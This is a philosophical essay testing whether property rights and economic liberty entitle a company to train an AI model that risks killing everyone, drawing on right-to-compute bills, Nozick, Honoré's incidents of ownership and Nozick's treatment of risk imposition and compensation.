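# Economic liberty and property rights as grounds for building risky AI systems

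## The claim that owners may build dangerous AI with their own property

Economic liberty is the freedom to work, trade, make contracts, run a business and use what one owns. Nearly every kind of liberal philosopher values it, though they disagree about its limits and what may override it. AI companies rely on this freedom at every stage of development. To train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), a company buys or rents compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. It gathers data, hires engineers, and runs the chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model to fit the data. Some people hold that a company that acquired all this honestly may build whatever model it likes, even one that could harm people outside the business. Leaders of AI companies have warned that the harm could extend to everyone.

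Written out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. The company owns its chips and buildings, has lawful use of its data, and employs its staff under contracts they freely signed.
2. Owners may use what they own as they choose.
3. Training an AI model is a use of what the company owns.
4. Therefore the company may train the model, and nobody may stop it.

The main dispute is over premise 2, though critics also attack premise 1. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026), holds that AI companies fed other people's writing and art into their models without permission or payment. But a model would be just as dangerous if the company had paid for all its training data, so it is worth granting premise 1 and testing the rest of the argument.

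Premise 2 is plainly false if it has no limit, since owning a rifle doesn't permit anyone to fire it into a crowd. Defenders of the premise must therefore have some limit in mind, and the argument depends on what that limit is and whether a dangerous training run exceeds it.

Suppose a company owns a computing cluster outright and wants to use it to train a model, with a 1 in 100 chance that the training run kills everyone on Earth. This figure is hypothetical and isn't an estimate of the danger of any real model. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths (the chance multiplied by the number who would die) is 80 million, although the run would actually kill either everyone or no one.

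Two variants of this training run will be useful later. In the first, the chance of the same outcome is 1 in 1,000,000, which lowers the expected deaths to about 8,000. People accept small chances of killing others whenever they drive, so an objection to the original run that applies equally to this variant may prove too much. In the second, the chance stays at 1 in 100, but only a few neighbours, whom the company knows by name, could die. The company could explain the danger to them and offer them money to agree to it, and their heirs could sue if they died, none of which is possible when a company endangers everyone.

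### Who makes the argument

Organised advocates make the property argument in American state politics, usually calling it a "right to compute". The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act*. The model bill bases "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools" on the property rights in state constitutions. It would let government restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary to a compelling interest. Montana enacted a law of this type in 2025. Two supporters of a similar bill in New Hampshire wrote to the state's legislators on 29 January 2026. Hedger's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), written for NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, argues that the right to acquire and protect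 property covers "computational resources" as well as physical goods. Morabito's *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (2026), written for ALEC, stresses that the bill would move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. The bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) also calls for computing resources to have the same legal rights as traditional property.

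These advocates want a strong presumption in the owner's favour, which a government could overcome with good enough reasons. Morabito denies that the right would be a "blank check", and both letters list interests that could justify restrictions, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and keeping critical infrastructure safe.

Other opponents of AI regulation don't appeal to ownership. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that government should have the power to block training runs inside a company if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. This proposal directly challenges premise 2. But Tosin Akintola, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason (*Anthropic's CEO Wants the Government To Decide Which AI Models Reach the Market*, 2026), objected that officials would use the power arbitrarily, as they had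 already done against Anthropic, and that the rules would suppress competition. These are serious worries about who holds the power to stop a run, but they would apply equally if the company rented its computers from the state.

### Three grounds for economic liberty

Much older arguments for economic liberty underlie the policy letters. One starts from self-ownership, the view that people have the same rights over their own bodies and labour that an owner has over a thing. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued from self-ownership that people who mix their labour with something nobody owns, for instance by clearing and planting a field, make it theirs, so long as they leave enough and as good for others. Robert Nozick's similar modern theory holds that people justly own what they fairly acquired when it was unowned, or received by voluntary transfer from someone who justly owned it.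 On this theory, a company's title to its chips would rest on a long chain of such transfers. G. A. Cohen, a critic of Nozick, brought out how closely this ties property to the body. In *Self-Ownership*, Cohen (1986) wrote that taking someone's legitimate property may be less outrageous than taking his arm, "but it is an outrage of the same kind".

Premise 2 faces a problem because everyone else is a self-owner too. If the company's title to its chips deserves respect because it grows out of people's rights over their own bodies, then the bodies of the people it endangers deserve at least as much. Nozick built this into his definition of property, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. An owner has the right to choose among a "constrained set of options", which does not include violating other people's rights. *Anarchy, State and Utopia*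 (Nozick 1974) gives the example of someone who owns one of several water holes in a desert when all the others dry up through no fault of the owner. The owner may no longer charge what he likes. Nozick insists that the emergency overrides no right of the owner's, because the limit was part of the title from the beginning.

The water hole case is a limited analogy, since it concerns people who suffer because somebody else holds what they need to live, and a dangerous model would hurt them in another way. Still, it shows that even in Nozick's theory, owning something legitimately does not settle every question about how the owner may use it. Freeman (2011), in *Capitalism in the Classical and High Liberal Traditions*, adds that Locke himself did not object to governments regulating property for important public purposes.

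A second line of argument, about running one's own life, grew out of a dispute with John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave priority over economic goals to certain basic liberties, including free speech, the vote, the choice of an occupation and the ownership of personal belongings. He left out freedom of contract and the ownership of productive property, such as a factory or a shop. According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2011), he did so because he counted a liberty as basic only if people need it to develop two moral powers, the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life and the capacity for a sense of justice. In *Free Market Fairness*, John Tomasi accepted that test but argued that Rawls had applied it too narrowly. The review in Boston Review describes Tomasi's favourite example, Amy, who founded a dog-grooming shop called Amy's Pup-in-the-Tub,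 put money and years of effort into it, and can see it as her own achievement.

The philosopher Samuel Freeman objected that owning a business matters to Amy but not to everyone. Tomasi answered in *Reply to Samuel Freeman* that people need political liberty whether or not they enjoy campaigning. Likewise, he argued, a right to own productive property lets each person decide whether to start a firm, work for someone else's or join a cooperative. Without that right, in his view, other people can use the state to impose one arrangement on everyone.

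Freeman also objected that if these economic liberties were basic, they would block ordinary regulation, such as laws against price-fixing. Tomasi replied that the liberties have a "limited scope", covering only what people need to be responsible authors of their own lives, and that they give nobody a right to "completely unregulated activity across all economic domains". According to Boston Review, he also accepts regulation that protects third parties from the side effects of other people's dealings. His argument therefore gives little support to the example training run, which puts 8 billion other lives at stake. It is also doubtful that the argument applies to large companies. The reviewers point out that the state creates corporations, and that defending Amy's right to run her shop does not commit anyone to a strong corporate right against regulation. The company's founders and engineers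 do have lives of their own to direct, but they can do that without this training run.

A third defence of economic liberty is based on its results. Freeman counts Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman among its proponents. Hayek argued, roughly, that knowledge of what people want and how to supply it is scattered among millions of individuals, and that free markets use it better than any planner could. Adam Thierer applies this reasoning to AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer calls markets "a discovery process" in which competing firms find out which ideas work, and argues that government ownership would replace this process with political decisions.

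If good results justify the freedom to use property, then results also determine how far that freedom extends. Hayek accepted this. As Freeman notes, *The Constitution of Liberty* allows rules about methods of production and safety rules in building codes, and Hayek wrote there that recognising private property "does not determine what exactly should be the content of this right". Thierer likewise leaves room for generally applicable regulation. The idea of market discovery fits the example training run especially poorly, because such discovery depends on other people surviving failures and learning from them.

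Hayek's followers have a good reply, though. Officials may be unable to tell a training run with a 1 in 100 risk from one with a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, and if they stop both, the world loses whatever benefits the safer model would have brought. The example stipulates the risk, but real regulators have to estimate it, so an argument from results has to count their mistakes as well as the company's.

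### What kind of right, and against what

Much of the disagreement about premise 2 comes from the word "right", which covers several different things.

A moral right need not be a legal one. Wheeler (2009), in *Property Rights as Body Rights*, defines a natural right as one that a person has "independently of institutional arrangements". Montana's legislature created a legal right to compute, but it could not create a natural one, nor could New Hampshire take one away by failing to enact the bill. Advocates tend to conflate the two. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute writes in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that a right-to-compute law affirms an existing right. Whether that right exists is a question for moral philosophy, and the text of a statute is not evidence either way.

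Philosophers also distinguish a permission from a claim against interference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has permission to scratch their nose if they have no duty not to, and a claim if other people have a duty not to interfere. The two usually go together, but a person can have a permission without a claim. When two shoppers reach for the last loaf on a shelf, each may take it, and neither does wrong by getting there first. The conclusion of the property argument includes both a permission (the company may train the model) and a claim against everyone else (nobody may stop it). Someone could accept that the company does no wrong by starting the training run and still hold that the people it endangers may prevent it.

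Nozick also holds that people may do whatever does not violate the claims of others. What the company may do therefore depends on other people's claims against it as well as on what it owns. Wernick, who defends property rights, makes a similar point in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, which argues that the AI debate has neglected the rights ordinary people hold against whoever controls the technology.

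A claim against seizure is also different from a claim to build dangerous AI. Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies. Somin replies that this would be outright confiscation, and that the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. But a government that must pay a family before taking their house may still forbid them to keep dynamite in the cellar. Similarly, one can fully agree with Somin and still think that a government may forbid the example training run.

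Harming people means leaving them injured, poorer or dead. Risk imposition means exposing them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The example training run imposes a risk on everyone every time, even though it harms nobody in 99 cases out of 100.

Right-to-compute advocates mostly want government to wait for harm, or something close to it, before acting. Hedger criticizes regulators for demanding "the unrealistic elimination of all risk" but would let the state step in where there is "real harm". Morabito wants agencies to focus on "tangible, proven threats", and Barkley would punish harmful conduct and leave general capability alone. This is sensible enough for deepfake fraud, where a victim complains, a court convicts, and the next fraudster has a reason to hesitate. Wernick relies on the same sequence in proposing that courts put a price on harms case by case.

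In the neighbours variant, part of that sequence is still possible because the heirs can go to court. In the original example none of it is possible, because before the run there is only a risk, and if the run goes wrong there will be no court left and no one to bring a case. A rule against intervening before harm occurs would therefore permit the run.

The advocates do not hold to that rule in every case. Barkley approves of Montana's requirement that anyone who uses AI to operate critical infrastructure keep a risk-management policy, a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, Nozick also allowed people to prohibit some acts merely because they are risky, provided they compensate those the prohibition disadvantages, though he never settled how great the risk must be. A defender of property who accepts even one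 such precaution has to specify in premise 2 which risks an owner may impose on other people without asking them.

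## What an owner of computing hardware is entitled to do: Honoré's account of ownership

Premise 2 of the property argument, that owners may use what they own as they choose, makes ownership sound like a single right. Lawyers usually describe it as several. The standard list comes from the essay "Ownership" (1961) by A. M. Honoré, whom an editorial introduction to the essay (2012) describes as internationally known for his work on ownership, legal causation and Roman law. Honoré wanted to say what a full owner has in any mature legal system. He arrived at eleven incidents of ownership, his term for the separate rights, duties and liabilities that together make it up. For a company that owns a computing cluster, they come out roughly like this:

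1. Possession. The company has exclusive physical control of the machines, so it may lock the building and call the police on intruders.
2. Use. It may run its own programs on the chips.
3. Management. It decides who else may use the chips and on what terms, as a cloud provider does when it rents out machines.
4. Income. It keeps the rent those customers pay.
5. Capital. It may sell the chips, run them until they fail, or put them through a shredder.
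6. Security. Nobody may take the cluster merely because they want it or would put it to better use.
7. Transmissibility. A human owner could leave the cluster to heirs, and they to theirs. A company can pass it to whoever takes over the business.
8. Absence of term. Ownership has no end date, unlike a three-year lease of the same machines.
9. The prohibition of harmful use. The company may not use the cluster to harm other people.
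10. Liability to execution. If the company doesn't pay its debts, a court may order a sale of the cluster for the benefit of its creditors.
11. Residuarity. When a customer's lease runs out, the right to use the machines returns to the company.

A ban on the example training run would leave nearly all of the company's ownership rights intact. The company could still lock its doors, rent the machines to weather forecasters, keep the rent, or sell the machines. The ban would restrict only use and management, which the prohibition of harmful use already limits. Senator Sanders's plan to seize stock, by contrast, would infringe the shareholders' right to security.

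Honoré was describing legal systems, so a believer in natural property rights could object that his prohibition of harmful use only reflects restrictions that governments had no right to impose. But Nozick, who defended natural property rights, included a similar limit in his own definition of property.

### The prohibition of harmful use

Honoré explained the prohibition with everyday examples. The owner of a car may drive it freely, but not to run a neighbour down or demolish his gate. A landowner may build, but not so that the building collapses onto the land next door. Honoré observed that these limits are so familiar that people seldom think of them as part of ownership, yet without them ownership would be a destructive force. Lawyers have an old Latin maxim to the same effect, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (use what is yours so as not to injure what is another's). Honoré later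 widened the prohibition into a duty to prevent harm, which also obliges owners to stop others from using their things to hurt people. Under that duty, a cloud provider would have to refuse a customer who wanted to carry out the example run on its machines.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that rules against harmful use have nothing to do with ownership. Jaworski (2010), in *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship or, Ownership, duty free*, retells the objection using the example of a knife, which nobody may use to stab another person, no matter who owns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised 2026) agrees with Waldron and classes the rule against killing someone with one's own gun among the "background rules of conduct", which are "not strictly property rules".

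The dispute makes little difference to the company. Honoré treats the prohibition on harmful use as part of ownership, while Waldron treats it as a general rule that binds everyone. On either view, the company never had a liberty to harm people, so a ban on dangerous training takes away nothing it had. Even Jaworski, who defends a strong conception of ownership on which owners may sell or destroy their things as they please, limits them to what "general background reasons" allow.

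The two views differ on who has the duty. Many AI developers rent their chips, and in those cases a duty attached to title would bind the cloud provider that owns the machines but not the developer who designs and starts the run. Waldron's general duty binds the developer directly.

On the other hand, owners do seem to have some duties that passers-by lack. Jaworski imagines Patricia, who sees two boulders, one on her land and one on public land, teetering above a canyon road where a man is walking. Many people feel she has a stronger reason to secure her own. Jaworski explains this by arguing that ownership keeps everyone else away from the thing owned. Strangers can't walk into a house to check that the water heater won't explode, so they face more uncertainty, and the owner acquires a duty to inspect the heater and make it safe. The duty comes from imposing risk or uncertainty on others,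 and ownership is only one way to do that.

This fits AI companies rather well. Outsiders can't enter the data centre or examine a half-trained model, so they depend on the company to look for dangers. They know just as little about the work of a developer who rents its chips and keeps its results secret, so on Jaworski's reasoning that developer has the same duty. But his argument concerns what people owe when they impose risks they are allowed to impose, and leaves open whether anyone may start the example run.

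A second difference concerns new regulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the rule about guns with zoning, such as an order forbidding the owner of a building in a historic district to replace it with a skyscraper. Zoning, unlike that rule, takes a decision about the thing away from its owner. A ban on the example run resembles the rule about guns, whereas a cap on the electricity that data centres may draw would resemble zoning. A licence requirement for every training run above a certain size falls between the two, because it would hold up safe runs along with dangerous ones. There may be excellent reasons for such a requirement, particularly if officials can't tell the runs apart beforehand, but the owner of a safe project would still lose a liberty that even Honoré grants.

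They might claim it anyway by stretching the word "harmful". *Of landlords and tenants* (Ti, 2022) uses Honoré's prohibition to defend the British emergency laws of 2020 that protected business tenants from losing their leases over unpaid rent. Those laws may well have been justified, but ending the lease of a tenant who doesn't pay is ordinarily an exercise of the landlord's rights. If a pandemic makes that a harmful use, it is hard to think of a regulation that the prohibition couldn't cover. Some constitutions, such as Germany's, openly give property a broad social obligation. Honoré's prohibition is more persuasive when "harm" keeps its narrow meaning of injury to people or damage to what they own. Killing everyone would be harm even in this narrow sense, but the example run would probably kill no one.

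### Whether a risky use is a harmful use

Honoré's examples seem to give different answers to whether creating a risk is enough to make a use harmful. He wrote that people may let off fireworks on Guy Fawkes Night, but not in such a way as to set fire to a neighbour's house, which suggests that a use is harmful only when it causes damage. But he also wrote that a car owner may not drive without insurance. An uninsured driver who gets home safely has injured nobody and has only exposed other people to the chance of an injury that no one will pay for.

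If a use counts as harmful only when harm actually follows, the limit on harmful use can't help an engineer decide whether to start a run or an official decide whether to intervene. The company would turn out to have acted within its rights in 99 cases out of 100, but nobody could know whether this case was the exception until the run was over.

If any chance of harm made a use harmful, Honoré's prohibition of harmful use would forbid even driving, which he plainly allowed. So "harmful" has to mean something like "too risky", and applying the prohibition requires a way to measure risk.

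There are at least two ways to measure how harmful a use is, and they rank the variants differently. Suppose the neighbours variant puts five neighbours in danger, each with a 1 in 100 chance of death, so the expected number of deaths is 0.05. In the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, each person on Earth faces a chance 10,000 times smaller, but the expected number of deaths is 8,000. People who care most about what the company does to each individual will think the neighbours variant much worse, while people who add up deaths will think it far better. The idea of harmful use does not determine which measure is right.

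The original run exposes each person to the same 1 in 100 risk as the neighbours variant and has the highest expected number of deaths of the three, so if either variant is too risky to count as an ordinary use of property, the original is too. The neighbours variant is hard to defend as ordinary use unless the neighbours agree to it. If a builder admitted that his crane had a 1 in 100 chance of falling on the house next door, his ownership of the crane would be a weak defence.

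The company might answer that society permits driving because of its benefits, and that a powerful model could bring larger ones. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't rest on ownership, since the same benefits would count in favour of a training run on rented machines or in a government laboratory. The risks are also less reciprocal than those of driving, because most people whom drivers endanger also drive or ride in cars, while hardly anyone whom the company endangers has a computing cluster that could endanger the company in return.

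### Ownership as exclusion and as a bundle

Some theorists think a list of eleven incidents hides what is essential. Merrill (1998) argues in *Property and the Right to Exclude* that a person has property in a valued resource if, and only if, they can exclude others from it. Owners usually have other rights too, such as the right to consume or transform the thing, but Merrill calls these "purely contingent". On this account, a ban on the example run would leave the company's property in the cluster intact, since the company could still keep everybody else out. The ban might be unwise or unfair, but the company would have to argue this on grounds other than its ownership of the cluster.

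The legal philosopher James Penner also starts from exclusion but gives use a larger part. On his theory, as Rostill (2024) sets it out in *The Pluralities of Property*, people have an interest in deciding how to use things without interference. To protect that interest, everyone has a duty not to use, damage or seize what belongs to others, which leaves owners free to do as they wish. Penner adds that the various versions of a right to use can be restated as rights to exclude, in passages from his *The Idea of Property in Law* reproduced by C4SIF (2025), a website opposed to the ownership of ideas. For example, "the company may use its chips" becomes roughly "everybody else must leave the chips alone".

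The restated right is narrower than premise 2 needs. Penner's interest is in freedom from interference, and it doesn't extend to every use an owner might want. Rostill gives the example that owning a piano doesn't give anyone a right to force Elton John to play it. In ordinary law, someone can also have the right to exclude others from property without being free to use it as they like. A trustee, for example, may keep strangers off the trust's land but may not use it for his own benefit. Penner also denies that ownership includes a right to sell, which he assigns to a separate interest in making bargains. If he is right, the company's contracts with its staff and customers need a separate defence based on economic liberty more broadly.

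The barrier does explain why the conclusion that "nobody may stop it" can sound plausible. A frightened neighbour can't simply walk into the data centre and cut the power. Penner illustrates the duty to keep off with a basket of apples that someone finds at the edge of a wood. Another person gathered them for some purpose, and taking them would defeat that purpose. Rostill asks what happens if the finder knows that the gatherer has poisoned the apples to kill someone. Penner accepts that the duty isn't "absolute". That could mean that the danger outweighs the finder's reason to leave the apples alone, or that the finder has no such reason. Rostill thinks the second view is at least not obviously wrong.

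Unlike a poisoner, an AI company hopes that nobody will die, but the same choice arises when someone breaks in and stops the example run. If the intruder had a duty to keep out and the danger outweighed it, the intruder may have acted rightly and still owe the company for the broken door. If there was no duty to respect a use this dangerous, the intruder may owe nothing.

The people in danger also have rights to exclude others from their bodies and homes, but the law protects those rights unevenly. Merrill, in *Trespass, Nuisance, and the Costs of Determining Property Rights*, notes that when an intrusion falls under nuisance (wrongful interference with a neighbour's use of land) rather than trespass, the landholder must show substantial harm. The landholder must usually also show that the costs of the intrusion outweigh its benefits, and even then may win only money. A model still in training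 has not physically entered anyone's land, so there is no trespass, and before a disaster there is no substantial harm to support a nuisance claim.

Unlike Merrill, bundle theorists don't look for an essence of property. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that an owner has whatever entitlements the law grants in the particular case, and that no prior idea of property guides the courts. They point to how much those entitlements vary among kinds of resource and among countries. On this theory, whether the company may carry out the example run depends on whether the law has put that liberty in its bundle. The company therefore can't cite its ownership against a legislature that is deciding what the bundle should contain. But a legislature could also add the liberty, and the bundle theory gives the people in danger no ground for complaint. They would have to appeal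 to something else, such as their right not to be killed.

The economist Ronald Coase took this way of thinking far in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), where he treated the right to do something harmful, such as making smoke, as a resource that people could buy and sell. Claeys (2011), in *Bundle-of-Sticks Notions in Legal and Economic Scholarship*, argues that "bundle of rights" is neither an accurate definition of property nor a helpful metaphor in Coase's work. This criticism has some force here, because treating the liberty to endanger everyone as a right that the law might give to either side skips the question of why the company should be a candidate for it.

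In *Potentiality, Actuality, and "Stick"-Theory* (2011), Penner argues that bundle theorists treat interests an owner could create for others, such as a lease, as rights that already exist. It would be a similar mistake to think that the company holds a separate right to run each possible program on its chips, so that prohibiting any program confiscates a right.

### Model weights and licensed data

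Smith (2014), in *The Thing About Exclusion*, replied to Merrill that property is unified by the way legal relations between people run through things, and that exclusion isn't its essence. This arrangement is useful because a stranger walking past a data centre, for example, can know to stay out without knowing who owns it or what happens inside.

Several of Honoré's incidents of ownership fit a trained model's weights badly. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the finished model responds, and a company stores them as a file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one person's use of an intellectual product doesn't prevent anyone else's. A thief can copy the weights and leave the company's file in place, whereas stealing a rack of chips deprives the company of them. The company therefore can't be sure that it alone possesses the weights,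 and if someone else has a copy, deleting its own no longer destroys the model.

In practice, companies protect weights mainly through secrecy and contract. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and US courts treat trade secrets as property under the Constitution for some purposes. This protection is weaker than ownership of a chip, because it gives no claim against a rival who independently trains a similar model and it ends once the information becomes public. It is doubtful whether copyright covers weights, because a training process, rather than a person, sets their values.

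Penner's theory has trouble with intangible property as well. According to Rostill, Penner first argued that the duty to keep off other people's things also protects intangibles such as debts, but later abandoned the idea. Penner now holds that the owner of a debt has a right that outsiders normally can't extinguish and a power to transfer it. Secret weights don't fit that description either, since an outsider can end the secrecy by posting the file online.

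With training data, the company often owns even less. In Merrill's example, someone who buys a Tom Wolfe novel in a bookshop owns that copy, but Wolfe's copyright covers reproduction of the text. Similarly, a company that licenses a newspaper's archive might own the disks that hold the articles, but it may copy the articles only as far as the licence and copyright law allow. "Lawful use of its data" in premise 1 therefore often means use that somebody else has permitted, on their terms. Even a perfect licence adds nothing to the company's case for the example run, because the newspaper can't waive other people's objections to being killed.

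The ease of copying also affects when an owner can prevent harm. A company that finds its cluster being used dangerously can switch the machines off, but it can't recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. Any duty to keep others from using the weights harmfully therefore has to take effect beforehand, in decisions about security and whether to publish. After that, a duty that applied only to owners would not cover most of the people able to do damage. Waldron's general duty still applies to them because it doesn't depend on who owns the thing being used.

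## Nozick's unanswered question about risk, and paying people for being exposed to it

A company deciding whether it may start a dangerous training run needs to know how much risk makes a use of property harmful. Honoré left this question open. Nozick, who wanted owners to have more freedom than most philosophers do, took it up in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* but admitted that he had not found an answer.

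The chapter is part of an argument with anarchists. Nozick imagines people without a state who hire private agencies to protect them. A few loners prefer to enforce their own rights, and one of them might identify thieves by reading tea leaves. Sooner or later he will punish an innocent client of one of the agencies. Nozick asks whether the agency may stop him now or must wait until he has hurt someone and then make him pay compensation.

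Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around them, and a boundary crossing is an act that enters the area inside the line. Consent makes a crossing permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery, but crossings without consent are harder to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the chapter using the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take someone's car without permission, while under a liability rule, anyone may take it without asking if they compensate the owner. Nozick begins by asking why liability rules shouldn't protect everything people have, including their bodies.

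### Why people may not cross any boundary and pay afterwards

Full compensation, as Nozick defines it, leaves the victim no worse off than if the boundary crossing had never happened. It therefore gives the whole benefit of the deal to the person who crosses the boundary. Suppose a company would pay up to $500 to run a noisy test beside someone's house, and the householder would put up with the noise for $100. If they bargain beforehand, the price will fall between the two figures. If the company may run the test first and pay full compensation later, it pays $100 and keeps the $400 gain. Nozick had no theory of the just price, but he saw no reason why the person who crosses the boundary should always get the best price. The fair amount is whatever the two would have agreed on, which he called market compensation, and the best way to discover it is to let them negotiate.

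A duty to pay also deters only people who expect to get caught. Let q be the chance of getting caught, G the gain from the crossing, and C everything the offender would then have to pay, including the cost of the trial. In a simplified version of Nozick's formula, the crossing looks worthwhile whenever

(1 − q) × G > q × C.

The company planning the example training run would owe something only if the run killed everyone, and in that case q is zero because nobody would be left to catch it. Its staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But each of them risks only their own life and may gain a fortune, and they have no reason besides conscience to count the other 8 billion lives.

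Nozick thought his argument from fear was more interesting. A man who hears that his neighbour broke an arm and received $2,000 in compensation may think the neighbour lucky. If a stranger tells the same man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," the man will spend the month jumping at noises. If a society allowed assault as long as the attacker paid compensation, most of the frightened people would never be assaulted, so nobody would compensate them for their fear. Few people would feel the same dread about a law that let others borrow their cars and pay for the inconvenience. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in stopping an act that frightens many more people than it injures.

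He also considered someone who announces a dangerous act in advance and offers to pay everyone the announcement frightens. An honest AI company would be in roughly this position before the example run. Nozick thought almost no one could afford these payments, and in a footnote he wondered whether such a person could hand out tranquillisers instead.

The joke points to a weakness in the argument, which depends on what people happen to know and feel. A company that trained its model in secret would frighten nobody, yet everyone would face the same 1 in 100 chance of death. Nozick seems to have noticed this. In the next chapter he says the agency may surely stop a loner who uses a very unreliable method once every ten years, even though something so rare would not create general fear. So there must be something wrong with imposing the risk apart from the fear it causes.

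Finally, no payment can compensate for some injuries, such as being killed, so nobody can use a permission to inflict them "provided one pays". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a right that began with the protection of a liability rule then ends up with the equivalent of a property rule. This would rule out the company's run if the company knew it would kill everyone, but the company expects to kill no one.

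### Why not forbid every crossing without consent

Although paying afterwards is unsatisfactory, Nozick also rejects punishing every crossing to which the victim did not agree. People cause accidents despite the best intentions, and punishing every accident would make everyone's life insecure. Sometimes nobody can get consent at a reasonable cost. The person affected may be in a monastery under a six-month vow of silence, or an act may be certain to affect somebody, though nobody can find out whom. A rule that punished all such acts would lose their benefits.

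An economist might suggest allowing a crossing whenever bargaining beforehand would cost more than compensating afterwards. Nozick calls this the most efficient policy but doesn't think efficiency is enough to justify crossings that bring only marginal benefits. Even when the payment is generous, other people have still used the victim and upset his plans. He adds that allowing crossings whose benefits are "great enough" doesn't help much unless society has some way of deciding which those are.

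Asking 8 billion people for permission would be extremely expensive, and the company might argue that its model's benefits are great enough to excuse it from trying. But Nozick's exception is for cases where something other than the victim's refusal prevents consent. Many of the 8 billion would refuse if asked, and the expense of asking everyone else doesn't excuse exposing them to the risk. In the neighbours variant, the company doesn't have this excuse, because it could ask everyone in an afternoon.

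### How small a chance of harm violates a right

Nozick's section on risk (pages 73 to 78) begins with risks that add up. Thousands of similar acts can be frightening together even if each one carries too little risk to cause alarm. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, but if only some are allowed, someone has to choose which, and in a society without a state nobody has the authority to do that. Nozick remarks that a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the revolver, yet people allow the railway because they value it.

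Nozick then asks how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates someone's rights. A single cut-off probability for every harm would be crude, since a 1 in 100 chance of a bruise is nothing like a 1 in 100 chance of death. It seems better to multiply the two. Let p be the probability that an act harms a particular person, H the size of that harm, and v some fixed value that is the same for all acts. The act violates the person's rights if

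p × H ≥ v.

Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a harm of $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use when deciding how much to spend on safety. The example run then imposes an expected harm of $100,000 on each person alive, and the 1 in 1,000,000 variant imposes $10. If v is $50, the example run violates everyone's rights and the variant violates no one's, which many people would find about right.

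The same test also has to apply to harms that are certain to happen. If v is $50, a pickpocket who takes $20 has violated nobody's rights. But the natural-rights tradition, to which Nozick belongs, holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. To respect that, v would have to be no more than a penny, and then any chance of death above 1 in a billion would violate the rights of the person exposed to it. That would probably rule out ordinary driving. Since the tradition recognises no smallest theft, v has to fall towards zero, which makes every risk a violation.

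Nozick could not see a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to decide which probabilities of harm are too high to impose on others. He suggested in a footnote that it might be a mistake to start with a continuous scale of probabilities and then look for a threshold. A theory might instead use other considerations, so that it forbade one act while allowing another with a higher expected harm. (One such consideration could be whether the people in danger benefit from the activity.) But he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

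This is a serious gap in his theory, but it doesn't help the company much. Nobody can say exactly when a party becomes too loud for the neighbours, but a concert sound system at three in the morning clearly is. On the figures above, the example run respects everyone's rights only if v is more than $100,000. But then stealing $100,000 from each person would respect their rights too, which no defender of property could accept. The gap matters much more for the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, which a defender of natural rights can't clearly forbid or clearly allow.

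### Three rules applied to the example run

Without a line to rely on, Nozick sets out three ways of dealing with a risky act:

1. Prohibition. Nobody may do it, and anyone who does it faces punishment, even if it turns out to hurt no one.
2. Paying the injured. Anyone may do it, provided they compensate the people whose boundaries they actually cross.
3. Paying the exposed. Anyone may do it, provided they compensate everyone who undergoes the risk, whether or not it leads to harm.

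Under prohibition, the company may not start the run. If it must instead compensate the injured, it may start the run and pay only for injuries that occur. The law treats many ordinary accidents this way, and the rule suits advocates who want government to act only after harm occurs. In the example, the company could proceed without ever paying compensation, because the run would either injure nobody or kill everyone.

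Nozick noticed that a dead victim can't enjoy compensation, so he proposed that people could sell the right to the payment while they are alive. In the neighbours variant, if the company would owe $10 million for a death, each neighbour holds a claim with a 1 in 100 chance of paying out. A firm that buys many such claims might pay something under $100,000 for each, and the neighbour could spend the money now. This works only if there are buyers who expect to outlive the seller. In the original run, the claim would pay out only if the buyer had also died, so it is worthless. An insurer would also sell the company cheap cover against killing everyone, because it would never have to pay a claim.

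Paying people for being exposed to the risk is therefore the only form of compensation that costs the company anything. They would get the money before the run, while they could still use it. Nozick thought this rule plausible if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing, and he compared the people exposed to workers who are paid more for dangerous jobs.

Rabinowitz (1978) pointed out in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, that the comparison is flawed. A worker can turn the job down, and will probably insist on further compensation if he gets hurt. Someone whom Nozick's rule protects can do neither. If he dislikes the terms, his only option is to leave the area at his own expense. Rabinowitz was thinking of ordinary local dangers, and the objection is much stronger when the area is the whole planet, because no one can leave.

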